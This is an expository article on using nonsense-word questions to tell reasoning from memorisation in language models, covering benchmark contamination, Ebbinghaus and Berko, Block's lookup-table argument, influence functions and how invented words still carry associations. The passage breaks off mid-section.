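# Nonsense-word questions as a test of reasoning in language models, and their limits as evidence against memorisation

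## Nonsense-word questions and the argument for using them

A nonsense-word question is a test question in which invented words or random strings of letters stand in for the words that carry its content. Researchers put such questions to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to find out whether a model can reason or only remembers. Here is a complete one:

> Every wumpus is a jompus. No jompus is bright. Max is a wumpus. True or false: Max is bright.

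The answer is "false". Max is a wumpus, so Max is a jompus, and since no jompus is bright, Max is not bright. Remembering something about wumpuses cannot replace those two steps. If the second sentence were "Every jompus is bright", the correct answer would be "true", even though Max would still be a wumpus. Anyone who answered both versions from a fixed opinion about wumpuses would give the same answer each time and get one wrong.

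The style of the item comes from PrOntoQA, a computer-generated benchmark from Saparov and He's *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (2022). They also produced items about real categories. In one, Fae is a cat, every cat is a carnivore, no carnivore is herbivorous, and the model has to judge whether Fae is not herbivorous. A reader who sees only "Fae is a cat" will still get it right, because cats eat meat. *How to think step-by-step* (2024) gives a third kind of item, which makes false statements about real categories: carnivores are spicy, vertebrates are carnivores, Rex is a vertebrate, and therefore Rex is spicy. Knowledge of animals doesn't help with this item and may mislead. Items about wumpuses are meant to leave the model with no relevant knowledge, true or false, to draw on.

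### Why a high score is ambiguous

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes how probable each possible continuation is. It processes text as tokens, which are often pieces of words. A common word like "cat" is usually a single token, while "wumpus" may be split into several, perhaps "w", "ump" and "us", depending on the model. The developer trains the model on an enormous body of text, called its training data and much of it from the web, by adjusting billions of internal numbers until the predictions are good. The trained model can state many facts and reproduce some passages word for word. Here, "recall" means any use of something stored in training, whether a text, a fact or the solution to a known problem.

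To compare models, researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with an answer key. MMLU, a widely used benchmark, has thousands of multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic and professional subjects. Most benchmarks are public, and so is much of the training data, which can lead to contamination, the presence of test questions or close copies of them in a model's training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists the usual ways this happens. A web crawler picks up the benchmark's own files, or blog posts, teaching materials and worked solutions that keep the structure of the problem. Question-and-answer sets used in later rounds of training may resemble the benchmark, and some developers include test items on purpose to raise their scores. Paraphrases and translations also count as contamination, and a search for exact matches will miss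 them.

A contaminated model can score well without the skill the benchmark is supposed to measure. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a clear case. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems from public code repositories, and a model has to write a fix that passes hidden tests. OpenAI probed three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for signs that they had seen the problems before. All three could reproduce the original human-written fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for some of the tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only the task's identification number. OpenAI compares this to giving students the exam questions and answers in advance. They may not memorise them, but they will do better than students who never saw them. The company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

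The size of the effect is easiest to see in deliberately contaminated models. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, analysed results from small models that other researchers had trained on known material. Models trained on the test questions themselves scored on average 18.7 percentage points higher on the original wording than on paraphrases, after a correction for the difference between an untouched model's scores on the two versions. For models trained only on the legitimate practice questions, the corrected difference was about minus one point, which is indistinguishable from zero.

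Outside such experiments, testers have no record of the model's training data. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) cites a review that examined 55 studies and found no detection method that works reliably across types of contamination and stages of training. It concludes that not every high score is contaminated, but that testers can rarely rule contamination out, which weakens the inference from score to ability.

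One remedy is to write new questions and keep them private, as OpenAI recommends. This stops a model from relying on stored copies of the questions, but not on stored facts. It could still answer a new question about whether penguins fly by recalling what it has learned about penguins. Nonsense words are meant to prevent both kinds of recall.

### Four kinds of replacement

"Wumpus" is an invented word, a pronounceable string of letters with no dictionary meaning. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) used such words throughout a small artificial world modelled on real categories. Dogs became "gruds" and mammals "abmes". A model read that gruds are a type of abmes and then had to work out that abmes include gruds. The experimenters replaced every noun, adjective and verb to remove overlap with training data.

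Random strings go a step further. Their letters are in random order, so they are usually unpronounceable, such as "tltezi"; the question about Max might begin "Every tltezi is a qgrxo." One way to make them is to scramble real text. *Recognition, recall, and retention of few-shot memories in large language models* (2023), a study of what models remember after a few exposures, shuffled the words in normal sentences and then the letters inside each word, which left no regularity at the level of the sentence or the word.

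A reassigned word is a real word given a new, unrelated meaning. For instance, the rules of a block-stacking puzzle may use "attack" to mean "pick up". The word "attack" appears many times in the model's training data, but nothing the model learned about attacks is relevant to moving blocks.

The last kind keeps a real language but changes its spelling by a fixed letter mapping. For example, if g becomes b, a becomes u, t becomes k, o becomes i and s becomes m, Spanish "gato" and "gatos" (cat, cats) become "buki" and "bukim". A solver who sees enough such pairs can still work out that the plural adds one letter at the end, but can no longer get the answer directly from remembered Spanish vocabulary. Linguistics olympiad puzzles suit this treatment because a few example sentences contain all the information a solver needs. According to *Load-Bearing Context* (2026), the LingOly-TOO benchmark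 alters the surface form of such puzzles to control for memorisation.

The question about Max was nonsense from the start. Often, though, a researcher takes an existing question and changes its names or spelling but not its logic. The advantage of such a disguised question is that the researcher can compare a model's score on it with the score on the original.

### How researchers make invented words

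The simplest way to get nonsense words is to take them from a database. The ARC Nonword Database contains 358,534 English-looking monosyllables. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, used a subset that an earlier researcher had filtered and then checked by hand for plausibility. They added regular English endings, which gave 1,361 distinct forms, and substituted these for real words of the same part of speech, replacing a plural noun, for example, with an invented plural noun. This kept the grammar of each sentence but removed much of its meaning, as in Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky", after which they named their sentences.

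Other researchers generate words with a letter-sequence model, which is a table of how often each letter follows the letters before it in a list of real words. If the table looks back two letters, the probability that the letter *c* comes after the pair *ab* is

P(*c* | *ab*) = N(*abc*) / N(*ab*),

where N counts occurrences in the list. Suppose "um" occurs 200 times with some letter after it, and in 30 of those cases the letter is "p". Then the program, having just written "um", adds "p" with probability 0.15. It goes on drawing letters in this way until it draws an end-of-word mark. The output resembles English because every short stretch of it is about as common as it would be in English.

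Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026) describe a full version of this procedure in *DERELAB*, for a benchmark on how models revise conclusions when new facts arrive. They keep separate statistics for the beginning, middle and end of words, since "ng" can end an English word but cannot start one. They also smooth the table, so letter sequences absent from the list get a small probability instead of zero. Each candidate then goes through a legality check, and a final filter removes real English words, repeated characters and unpronounceable consonant clusters. The procedure produces names like "Kitylu", "Atool" and "Deraw".

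Setting the filter takes some judgement. *Verbing Weirds Language (Models)* (2024) used UniPseudo, a generator of the same family, to produce candidates modelled on 59 frequent six-letter words. A linguist then removed by hand those that were too similar to known English words or too distant from them, leaving 49, including "theord". The worry about tokens is another reason to avoid words too unlike English. The experiments with "gruds" and "abmes" used only four- or five-letter words with plausible English sounds, because odd strings might give a model trouble simply as strings. In those experiments, the models readily drew inferences about the invented things when given the facts.

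### Ebbinghaus and Berko

Psychologists used nonsense syllables long before language models existed. In *Memory* (1885), Hermann Ebbinghaus wanted to measure how fast a person learns and forgets. Ordinary material interfered with this because a line of poetry, for example, may be funny or beautiful, or may remind the learner of other lines they already know. So he built syllables from a consonant, a vowel sound and another consonant. He had 19 opening consonants, 11 vowel sounds and 11 closing consonants, which give 2,299 combinations (he reported "about 2,300"). He mixed the syllables, drew them at random to form series, and read each series aloud until he could recite it without hesitation.

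The lack of meaning was supposed to keep prior associations out of the experiment. Ebbinghaus did not think that it had done so completely. Some series were far easier to learn than others, to a degree he found "almost incomprehensible", and he put this down to the learner's mother tongue, which favours certain combinations of letters. (The psychologist Glaze later asked students which syllables meant something to them, and found that the syllables differed a good deal in this respect.)

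Jean Berko's use of invented words is closer to the modern one, because it aims at a conclusion about rules. *The Child's Learning of English Morphology* (1958) tested whether young children have a rule for forming plurals or only remember plurals they have heard. A child who says "witches" may have memorised the word, but a child who says that two of a thing called a "gutch" are "gutches" cannot have, because Berko made the word up. The best-known card in the test showed a bird-like animal with the words "This is a wug", then two of the animals, and left the child to finish the sentence "There are two". Of the preschool children, aged four and five, 76% said "wugs", as did 97% of the first-graders.

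The children did less well on other invented words. She had included one real noun, "glass", whose plural takes the same ending as the plural of the invented "tass". Among first-graders, 99% said "glasses", but only 39% said "tasses" and 38% said "gutches". One possible explanation is that most of these children had learned "glasses" as a single item and did not yet have the rule for that ending.

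Researchers who study language models have adopted both ways of reading the wug test. They treat success on an invented word as a sign that the model has learned a rule, and failure on an invented word alongside success on a real one as a sign that it is relying on memory. *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021) restates Berko's reasoning and raises the question of whether we can assume the made-up words are new to the model, as she assumed they were to the children.

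### The argument, and the reverse inference

Papers that use nonsense-word questions tend to explain why in a sentence or two. Saparov and He worry that a model may retrieve an answer it acquired in training, and report that models could still reason about fictional categories, where there is "nothing to retrieve from". Sadhu and colleagues make the stronger claim that, because their invented names have no prior meaning in any trained model, "correct responses can only arise from reasoning over the premises ...". The argument has three premises.

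First premise: an invented word brings with it nothing the model learned in training.

Second premise: so no stored text, fact or solution helps with the question.

Third premise: a model that reaches a correct answer without such help has reached it by reasoning.

Conclusion: a model that answers nonsense-word questions correctly is reasoning.

The first premise is about single words, and Ebbinghaus hoped the same was true of his syllables. The second is about whole questions and covers every kind of recall: a copy of the question with its answer, a fact such as that penguins cannot fly, or the worked solution to a puzzle the model has seen before. The third is that if the answer did not come from memory, the model must have derived it from the sentences in the question. Berko argued in the same way from "wugs", but her conclusion was about one rule of English, not reasoning in general.

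The conclusion applies to scores rather than single answers, because random guessing would get the question about Max right half the time. In tests by Sadhu and colleagues, where the possible answers were "yes", "no" and "unknown", GPT-5.1 correctly answered 93% of the easier questions about properties passed down a single chain of invented categories, and about 70% of the harder ones. According to the argument above, those percentages measure reasoning.

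The reverse inference is that a model's original score came at least partly from memory if it does worse on the same questions in disguise. Xiao and Cheng reason that, when questions are paraphrased, a model that memorised the published wording will do better on that wording, whereas a model that has the skill will do equally well on both. The gap is the average of *o* − *d* over all the pairs, where *o* is 1 for a correct answer to an original question and 0 for a wrong one, and *d* is the same for its disguised version. A model that correctly answers 180 of 200 originals and 130 of the 200 disguised versions has a gap of 0.25. The reverse inference treats a gap of zero as a sign of skill and a positive gap as a sign of memory, which assumes that the disguise has not made the questions harder in some other way.

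Models can score much lower in nonsense words than in English. *DecompSR* (2025) tested two models in both on spatial puzzles, in which the solver works through one or more steps to find where one thing lies relative to another. The prompt introduced the nonsense vocabulary through worked examples that gave each story in nonsense words and then in English, without a word-by-word translation. On single-step puzzles, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 0.99 in English and 0.51 in nonsense words, and the older GPT-4o scored 0.99 and 0.37. On five-step puzzles, o4-mini scored 0.65 and 0.34. Both models are long out of date, and the scores are of historical interest only. *DecompSR* presents the gap as a finding about whether a model can use newly introduced words. Someone who applied the reverse inference to the same scores would conclude that much of the 0.99 came from memory.

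## Recall, pattern matching and reasoning told apart

The argument for nonsense-word questions and the reverse inference both divide correct answers into those that came from memory and those that came from reasoning. But a model can reach a correct answer in at least six ways, and invented words rule out only some of them:

| How the model gets the answer | Example | Do invented words rule it out? |
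|---|---|---|
| Recall of a text: it has stored the question with its answer | "I speak without a mouth and hear without ears…" (an echo) | Yes, unless the reworded question is in the training data too |
| Recall of a fact: it retrieves a fact that settles the question | "Fae is a cat. Is Fae a herbivore?" (no) | Yes for facts about the replaced words, no for facts about the others |
| Recall of a method: it retrieves a general procedure and runs it on the case at hand | "What is the slope of the line through (1, 2) and (3, 8)?" (3) | No |
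| Pattern completion: it continues a regularity visible in the question | "tltezi qgrxo tltezi qgrxo tltezi…" (qgrxo) | No |
| Shortcut: it uses a feature that predicts the answer without the intended steps | Answering "false" about Max because the question contains "no" | Only if the shortcut depends on the meaning of a replaced word |
| Rule application: it derives the answer from rules in the question, step by step | Max is a wumpus, so a jompus, so not bright | No, and this is what the question is meant to test |

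Recall, pattern matching and reasoning can occur together. To infer from "every wumpus is a jompus" that Max, a wumpus, is a jompus, a model has to use the meaning of "every", which it learned in training. Applying a rule therefore always draws on some stored method. Pattern matching depends even less on what the words mean, since language models contain circuits that copy patterns of random tokens.

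A solver could answer the question about Max by saying "false" whenever the question contains "no" and "true" otherwise. Adding an irrelevant sentence would expose this shortcut. If the question contains both "Every jompus is bright" and "No jompus is loud", the correct answer is "true", but the shortcut gives "false". Swapping "No jompus is bright" for "Every jompus is bright" would not expose it, because the shortcut gives the correct answer to both versions.

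### Memorisation, comprehension and search

Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) use three categories instead of six in *Measuring AI Reasoning*. Memorisation is the near-exact reproduction or retrieval of a token sequence the model has seen before, and it usually fails when the wording changes much. Comprehension is a learned association between tokens that still holds when the wording is paraphrased. Reasoning is a search for a chain of intermediate concepts that connects the question to the answer.

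Their example of memorisation is an MMLU question that asks for the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof. Nobody could work out the name ("appeal to ignorance") from the question. Their example of comprehension is a question about Sammy, who wants to go where the people are. The association between "people" and "populated" is enough to pick the option "populated areas", and replacing "people" with "wumpuses" would remove that association. The example of reasoning is a question about a flawed study of a preschool programme. The solver has to consider what could have gone wrong and settle on the fact that many of the children had already had some other schooling.

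Nwadike and colleagues also give a formal version of the third category. A search passes through states

*s*₁ = *f*₁(*x*), *s*₂ = *f*₂(*s*₁), …, *s*ₖ = *f*ₖ(*s*ₖ₋₁),

and stops at the first *k* for which *H*(*x*, *s*ₖ) = 1. Here *x* is the question, each *s* is what the solver has established so far, each *f* is the operation it chooses next, and *H* is a test of whether it has reached the goal. In the question about Max, *s*₁ could be "Max is a jompus" and *s*₂ "Max is not bright", at which point the solver can stop. Several steps in a row are not enough to make this a search. Both the choice of the next step and the decision to stop must depend on what the solver has found along the way.

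By that standard, a benchmark containing only questions like the one about Max would be a poor test of reasoning, whatever words it used, because a fixed routine could carry out the same two steps in the same order every time. To test reasoning, the questions would have to vary in length and include sentences that don't help reach the answer.

Stored methods don't fit neatly into the three categories, but the paper's account of contamination covers them. A model that has seen three school maths problems of a certain kind may have to reason through the fourth. One that has seen 10,000 can match the next to a familiar pattern, which the paper compares to "muscle memory". This is task contamination, in which the training data contain a benchmark's practice examples. In the more severe kind of contamination, the training data contain the test questions themselves, which reduces the test to memorisation.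 Newly invented words protect well against the severe kind but poorly against task contamination, because after a model has practised on 10,000 questions about wumpuses and jompuses, the next one will fit a familiar pattern even if the creatures have new names.

### Testing for recall of a text directly

A tester can test for recall of an unaltered text by giving the model the beginning and asking for the rest. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) did this with 30 riddles from the internet. They also wrote an altered version of each riddle that looked like the original but had a plain answer. For example, "Feed me I live, give me water I die" describes fire, but if the last word is changed to "thrive", the answer is a plant or any other living thing.

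Nine models answered every question ten times. They got 84.9% of the genuine riddles and 50.7% of the altered ones right, while 100 human participants got 50.5% of the genuine riddles and 80.5% of the altered ones right. When a model got an altered riddle wrong, its answer nearly always relied on a trick that was no longer there.

For the completion test, the experimenters gave each model the first 40% of the words of a genuine riddle and told it to continue the riddle word for word. They chose 40% after a pilot. With 20%, it was often unclear which riddle was meant, and with 60%, the remainder was mostly a stock ending like "How is that possible?", which a model could guess. They scored each continuation from 0 to 1 by the longest sequence of words it shared with the original, and counted 0.8 or more as near-verbatim. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43% of the riddles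 near-verbatim, while Qwen3.5 reproduced 3%. All nine models could complete the riddle about the echo, but there were others that none could complete.

The models that reproduced more riddles also answered more of them correctly. The rank correlation was 0.88, where 1 would mean that both measures put the nine models in the same order. This alone is weak evidence of recall, because there are only nine models and a better model might both remember more and solve more. An analysis of individual riddles gives stronger evidence. When a model's continuation was one standard deviation closer to the original, its odds of answering that riddle correctly were 1.43 times as high, but its odds on the altered version were 0.76 times as high. This suggests recall, because a remembered answer would help with the genuine riddle but mislead on the altered one, while general skill should have raised both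 odds.

Still, a model that has memorised a text does not necessarily answer from it. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 97.7% on the genuine riddles to 34.6% on the altered ones, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had reproduced just as many, fell only from 96.0% to 86.0%. The experiment also left extended reasoning modes off and asked for a one-sentence explanation, so the models had little opportunity to work anything out in writing. Nwadike and colleagues argue that working in writing matters a great deal, because a single pass through a model has a fixed depth and a search of variable length needs intermediate steps.

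A model that fails the completion test may still be relying on recall. Qwen3.5 reproduced only one riddle near-verbatim, but it paraphrased many of them closely and answered 73.5% correctly. It may well have stored the gist of a riddle along with its answer. The test is most useful when a model passes it. A researcher who suspects that a model remembers the original questions behind a disguised set could run the test on those originals.

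### Stored procedures

Recall of a method is harder to detect, because the method may be spread over thousands of documents, none of which contains the question. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) studied it through the training data of two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They estimated how much each of 5 million documents used to train both models had made a given answer more or less likely.

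The direct way to find out would be to remove the document, train the model again and compare, which is hopeless for 5 million documents. Instead they used an approximation called an influence function:

*I*(*x*) = −∇*f*(θ)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*x*, θ).

Here θ is the model's internal numbers, *L*(*x*, θ) is its prediction error on document *x*, and *f* measures the probability it assigns to the answer. *H* (unrelated to the stopping test above) describes how sharply the total training error rises as the internal numbers move away from their trained values. Read from right to left, the formula starts with the direction in which the document pushes those numbers, calculates how far they would move given the rest of the training data, and converts that movement into a change in the answer's probability.

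Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as which mountain is the tallest, and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions were simple mathematics: two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line between two points, and linear equations. For the smaller model, the 500 most influential documents contained the answer to 55% of the factual questions and 7.4% of the reasoning questions. For the larger model, they contained the answer to 30% of the factual questions and none of the reasoning questions. A search of part of the sample found answers to individual steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions in documents ranked below the top 500, so a lack of answers in the data does not fully explain the low figures for reasoning.

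The influential documents for reasoning questions tended to show how to do that kind of problem. For all 20 slope questions, the larger model's top 100 documents included some that gave the procedure as an equation or code, such as a JavaScript function that divides the difference in *y* by the difference in *x*. Documents that mattered for one slope question also tended to matter for the others, even though the questions used different numbers. Control questions that looked similar but required no reasoning mostly did not show this pattern.

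Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models were applying procedures learned from many documents rather than retrieving answers. They call this evidence but not proof, since the 5 million documents are a small sample of the training data and the rest might contain rare documents that matter more. They think this unlikely for something as common as subtracting and multiplying small numbers. They also ignored the later rounds of training on instructions, and tested only kinds of problem that the models already got right at least 80% of the time. The models are long out of date.

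New numbers in a slope question, like new words in a question about wumpuses, make it unlikely that the answer is stored anywhere, but they don't change the procedure for finding it. "All A are B" is a standard form in logic textbooks, and a model that has learned to work with A and B can presumably do the same with wumpuses and jompuses. So the second premise, that no stored text, fact or solution helps with a nonsense-word question, may be true of the particular answer, but it is false if "solution" includes the way to get that answer.

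A defender of the argument can limit the second premise to particular answers and then count using a learned procedure as reasoning. I think most people would accept this for humans, who also learn the slope formula at school.

A stricter definition treats reasoning as search. A slope calculation would hardly qualify, because it always uses the same operations in the same order.

### Block's table

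Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes an extreme case, a machine that converses using only stored answers. Block was arguing against the view that intelligence is simply the capacity to respond sensibly in conversation, whatever the other party types. In an hour-long conversation, a person could type only finitely many strings of sentences, so programmers could in principle list every string in which one party's contributions are sensible. When the interrogator types a sentence, A, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the interrogator replies with C, the machine finds a string that begins with A, B and C and types its fourth sentence.

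Such a machine would respond sensibly to anything, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking in advance. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it.

New words have no effect on this machine, because its list covers every string of letters a typist could produce. It already contains the question about Max with "wumpus", "tltezi" or any other word in it. The list would be enormous. Block considers an estimate of 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings for a conversation of 100 sentences, more than the number of particles in the universe. He argues that the machine only has to be logically possible, since he is attacking a definition.

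Tests of language models are about programs that exist, so the size of a lookup table matters. There are 26⁶, or about 309 million, six-letter strings. With two invented categories, the question about Max has nearly 10¹⁷ versions, far too many for a model to store one by one. A tester who picks the strings at random can safely rule out a plain lookup table.

But a table's entries can contain blanks. A single entry that reads "Every X is a Y. No Y is Z. N is an X. True or false: N is Z", with the answer "false", covers all 10¹⁷ versions, and the machine only has to check that the same string appears wherever X does. To save memory, Block himself suggests storing shared openings only once, as branches of a tree, or combining a small number of trees with tricks from Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 program that imitated a psychiatrist. Given "You don't agree with me", that program could swap the pronouns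 and reply, "Why do you think that I don't agree with you?" The same trick would work on "You don't glorp with me."

A table with blanks handles changes of structure less well than changes of vocabulary. Ten sentences can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, and each order needs its own entry unless the program can ignore order. Longer chains and irrelevant sentences require still more entries. A programmer could replace these entries with one rule (if every X is a Y, and N is an X, then N is a Y) and have the program apply it until it reaches the answer. That program would meet the definition of reasoning as search, because the number of steps depends on the question. But on two-step questions in a fixed order, it would give the same answers as the table.

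So the third premise fails as it stands, because a correct answer that does not come from a stored copy may still come from a stored template. Block does not say where between the table and the rule intelligence begins. He thinks it takes a certain "richness" of information processing, and admits he wishes he could say more about it. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply, rejects his conclusion and argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence. If the reply is right, better questions might be enough to settle whether a model reasons, but if Block is right, someone will eventually have to examine its internal processing.

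### Fictional languages and the meaning of "pattern matching"

Critics of language models often say that the models only match patterns, which could mean anything from repeating a riddle to applying a rule of inference. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) tested a specific version of this claim, that surface statistics, such as which tokens tend to follow each other or occur together, explain everything a model does. They gave models descriptions of fictional languages in which the correct output would be very unlikely by those statistics, and showed them no sample outputs.

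The researchers ran each task 50 times on GPT-4o, OLMo 2, Llama 3, and Qwen3 with and without its thinking mode. In one set of tasks, the prompt listed letter pairs that are rare in English, such as "vf" and "qx". When GPT-4o had to write a story in a language built from these pairs, a median of 57% of the letter pairs in its output came from the list. When the prompt contained the same list but asked for a story in English, the figure was 0.2%. Having the pairs in the prompt was therefore not enough to make the model produce them. In another task, the models had to include an irrelevant second verb in every clause. When the instructions added that the two verbs should be unrelated in meaning, the similarity between them fell in every model.

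The translation tasks come closest to rule application. In language A, "Mary Marypq-gvijw gjyqazkqw" means that Mary spoke to her mother. To translate it into language B, a model has to move the verb to the middle and change its ending from *-qw* to *-jx*, because the same endings mark different tenses in B. It also has to build "Mary's mother" from the words for "she", "before" and "Mary". The result is "Mary gjyqazkjx pxmqiMary". Copying the *-qw* would put the sentence in the future tense. Qwen3 with thinking sometimes matched the answer key exactly.

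This is good evidence against the surface-statistics view, but some of the results are weaker than others. All the models' translations were closer to the correct answer than random strings were, which is easy to achieve when a model can copy "Mary" and the verb stems from the prompt. The prompt also included the B expression for "John's grandfather", so a model could have formed "Mary's mother" partly by analogy. A harder task prevented copying by requiring an answer in digits and punctuation that the prompt described only in words. On this task, Qwen3 with thinking had a median similarity to the correct answer of 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.06 for GPT-4o and zero for OLMo 2 and Llama 3. These models are well behind current ones, so the low scores don't show what models can do now.

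Zimmerman and colleagues searched eight large text collections for phrases from their prompts and answers. The only matches were for a paraphrase of one rule, in unrelated contexts. They could not search the private training data of the commercial models. They claim to have shown that models sometimes follow the meaning of an instruction even when familiar wording favours a different response. They looked only at outputs and do not claim to have shown that models reason.

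They also concede that, if patterns at any level of abstraction count, "essentially everything discussed in this paper can be described as pattern matching". Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas regard pattern matching as part of intelligence. Saying that a model only matches patterns therefore means little until the critic names the pattern. If the model relies on the word "no" in a question about Max, adding an irrelevant sentence will reveal this. If it applies the pattern "every X is a Y, and N is an X" as many times as the question requires, what the critic calls pattern matching is deduction.

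## What the form of an invented word gives away

The first premise, that an invented word brings with it nothing the model learned in training, is literally false for any word, because a model takes in words as tokens and has learned something about every token. A weaker premise could still be true, that what the model has learned about those tokens has no bearing on the answer.

### How an unseen word gets associations

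"Cormasive" is an invented adjective. Before a model can process it, a program has to split it into tokens from a fixed list. Developers usually make the list before training. They start with single characters, join the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a large sample of text, and repeat this tens of thousands of times. The program then applies the same joins, in the same order, to any new word. Suppose they include *o*+*r*, *a*+*s*, *v*+*e*, *i*+*ve*, *c*+*or* and *m*+*as*, in that order. The word goes through these stages:

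c·o·r·m·a·s·i·v·e → c·or·m·a·s·i·v·e → c·or·m·as·i·v·e → c·or·m·as·i·ve → c·or·m·as·ive → cor·m·as·ive → cor·mas·ive

If no other join applies, the model receives three tokens, "cor", "mas" and "ive". Another model's list might split the word differently.

The model then looks up each token's embedding, a long list of numbers, in a table. Training adjusted the numbers for "ive" whenever a word containing that token appeared. These were mostly rarer words, since a common word like "active" tends to have its own token. The model's layers combine the three embeddings with each other and with those of the surrounding words. The result may well mark "cormasive" as an adjective, because words with this ending usually are, even if nothing in the question explains what it means. A random string like "tltezi" splits into shorter tokens, which also have embeddings, even when they are single letters.

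### Syllables that remind people of something

Glaze found something similar in people in 1928, using nonsense syllables. A syllable's association value is the proportion of students who said it meant something to them, so a syllable that meant something to 12 of 15 students has a value of 80%. Syllables built in the same way had very different values. The value also predicts how easily people learn a syllable, which may explain part of the variation that puzzled Ebbinghaus.

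Many of these associations come from similar words. *The Inhibitory Mechanism in Learning Ambiguous Words in a Second Language* gives the example of "peacher", which may remind a learner of "peach" or "teacher". To avoid such words, its experimenters used a measure of distance from real vocabulary:

OLD20(*w*) = (1/20) · [*L*(*w*, *v*₁) + … + *L*(*w*, *v*₂₀)].

Here *v*₁ to *v*₂₀ are the 20 real words closest to *w*, and *L* is the number of letters one has to add, delete or replace to turn one word into the other. They regarded values below 2 as risky. "Wumpus" is one letter away from "rumpus", but its average distance to its 20 closest words would be larger.

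*Durational Differences of Word-Final /s/ Emerge From the Lexicon* goes further, arguing that invented words probably do carry meaning because they resemble words people already know. It cites an experiment in which the meanings of an invented word's neighbours helped predict how quickly people decided whether it was a word and how long they took to pronounce it. Invented words can even seem pleasant or unpleasant. *When the meaningless make sense* (Martínez-Tomás, Guasch and colleagues, 2026) provides ratings of wordlikeness and emotional tone for 4,800 invented Spanish words.

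### Real words, invented words and noise

Chu, Srinivasa Desikan and colleagues (2022), in *Signal in Noise*, looked for similar differences inside CharacterBERT, a language model that builds its representation of a string from the letters, without splitting it into tokens. The model represents each string as a point described by 512 numbers. The researchers computed these points for 40,000 common English words, 40,000 random strings of matching lengths, and 20,000 invented words from an online generator.

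They then flattened the 512 dimensions to two with a program designed to keep neighbouring points together. In the resulting plot, they drew a line along which real words and random strings differed most, and scaled it from 0 to 1. The median position was 0.75 for real words, 0.50 for invented words and 0.17 for random strings, with no sharp boundary between the groups.

A second test used the original 512 numbers, which avoided the distortion that flattening can cause. Chu and colleagues trained a simple classifier on half of the real words and half of the random strings, and it sorted the rest with 98.9% accuracy. When it had to put each invented word in one of the two groups, it classed 12,894 as real words and 7,106 as random strings. Some invented words, such as "flought", look familiar. The model represented some invented words more like English and others more like random strings,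 although experimenters tend to treat them as interchangeable.

Most of this concerns only whether a string looks like English, which has no bearing on whether Max is bright. The result that comes closest to meaning is that random strings ending in "s" formed their own cluster, nearer to the real words than most other random strings were. Chu and colleagues think this is because "s" marks the plural in English. If they are right, even a random string can suggest more than one of something.

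CharacterBERT is an old model, and unusual in that it doesn't use tokens. The study also examined only its final representations of single strings, and didn't test whether these affected any answers. In later experiments, researchers asked models and people what invented words might mean.

### Round words and pointed words

When shown a rounded shape and a spiky one, most people match the invented word "bouba" with the rounded shape and "kiki" with the spiky one. This is an example of sound symbolism, a tendency to associate certain speech sounds with certain qualities. The effect varies between languages. In the human data used for comparison in *Hearing Like Humans?* (Tsai, Chen and colleagues, 2026), English speakers made the expected choice for each word 88% of the time, but Mandarin speakers did so only slightly more than half the time.

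Tsai and colleagues tested eight models that accept recorded speech. In one experiment, the models were given recordings of 536 invented words and rated each from 1 to 7, once for how rounded it sounded and once for how pointed. The best model's ratings correlated at 0.47 with human listeners' ratings, and the highest correlation the human data allowed was 0.84. GPT-Audio-1.5 reached only 0.23. Yet when given recordings of "bouba" and "kiki" themselves, it labelled both in the expected way every time in eight of the ten languages analysed.

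One explanation for this contrast is that many web pages describe the experiment with "bouba" and "kiki", so a model can recall which word goes with which shape. An invented word is no longer new once people have written about it. "Wumpus" has the same problem, since it is the name of the monster in the 1970s computer game *Hunt the Wumpus*.

Models trained only on text don't hear words, but spelling can stand in for sound. In *Iconicity in Large Language Models*, Marklová, Milička and colleagues (2025) prompted GPT-4 to invent words for a fictional South American tribe whose words sound like what they mean. For "movement" it produced "Looana", and its output included the explanation that long vowels and flowing consonants suggest something continuous. The researchers then asked Czech and German speakers to match two of these words to two meanings.

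The 672 participants did better than people do with words from distant natural languages. In an earlier experiment of the same design, Czech speakers scored 57% on Turkish and 61% on Hindi, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both long out of date, did better on the invented words than the participants did. So an invented word's spelling can contain a usable hint about its meaning. But GPT-4 had instructions to include such hints. A generator that strings letters together by frequency doesn't choose them to suggest a meaning, so its words should reveal much less.

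### Choosing between "-ity" and "-ness"

When a question asks about the form of an invented word, the word's own form can decide the answer. For example, English commonly turns adjectives into nouns by adding "-ity" or "-ness", as in "availability" and "selfishness". A model might choose the ending for an adjective it has never seen by applying a rule, as Berko thought children did when they said "wugs". It might also choose by similarity to words it has stored, as a child might say "wugs" because of "bugs" and "rugs".

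Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025), in *Derivational morphology reveals analogical generalization in large language models*, compared these explanations. They chose GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, because its training data are public. They generated 50 invented adjectives for each of four endings and checked that neither the adjectives nor the nouns formed from them occurred in the data. They then gave GPT-J 12 different prompts, such as an instruction to turn the adjective into a noun, and computed the probability of each noun from its tokens:

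log P(noun) = log P(*t*₁ | prompt) + log P(*t*₂ | prompt, *t*₁) + …

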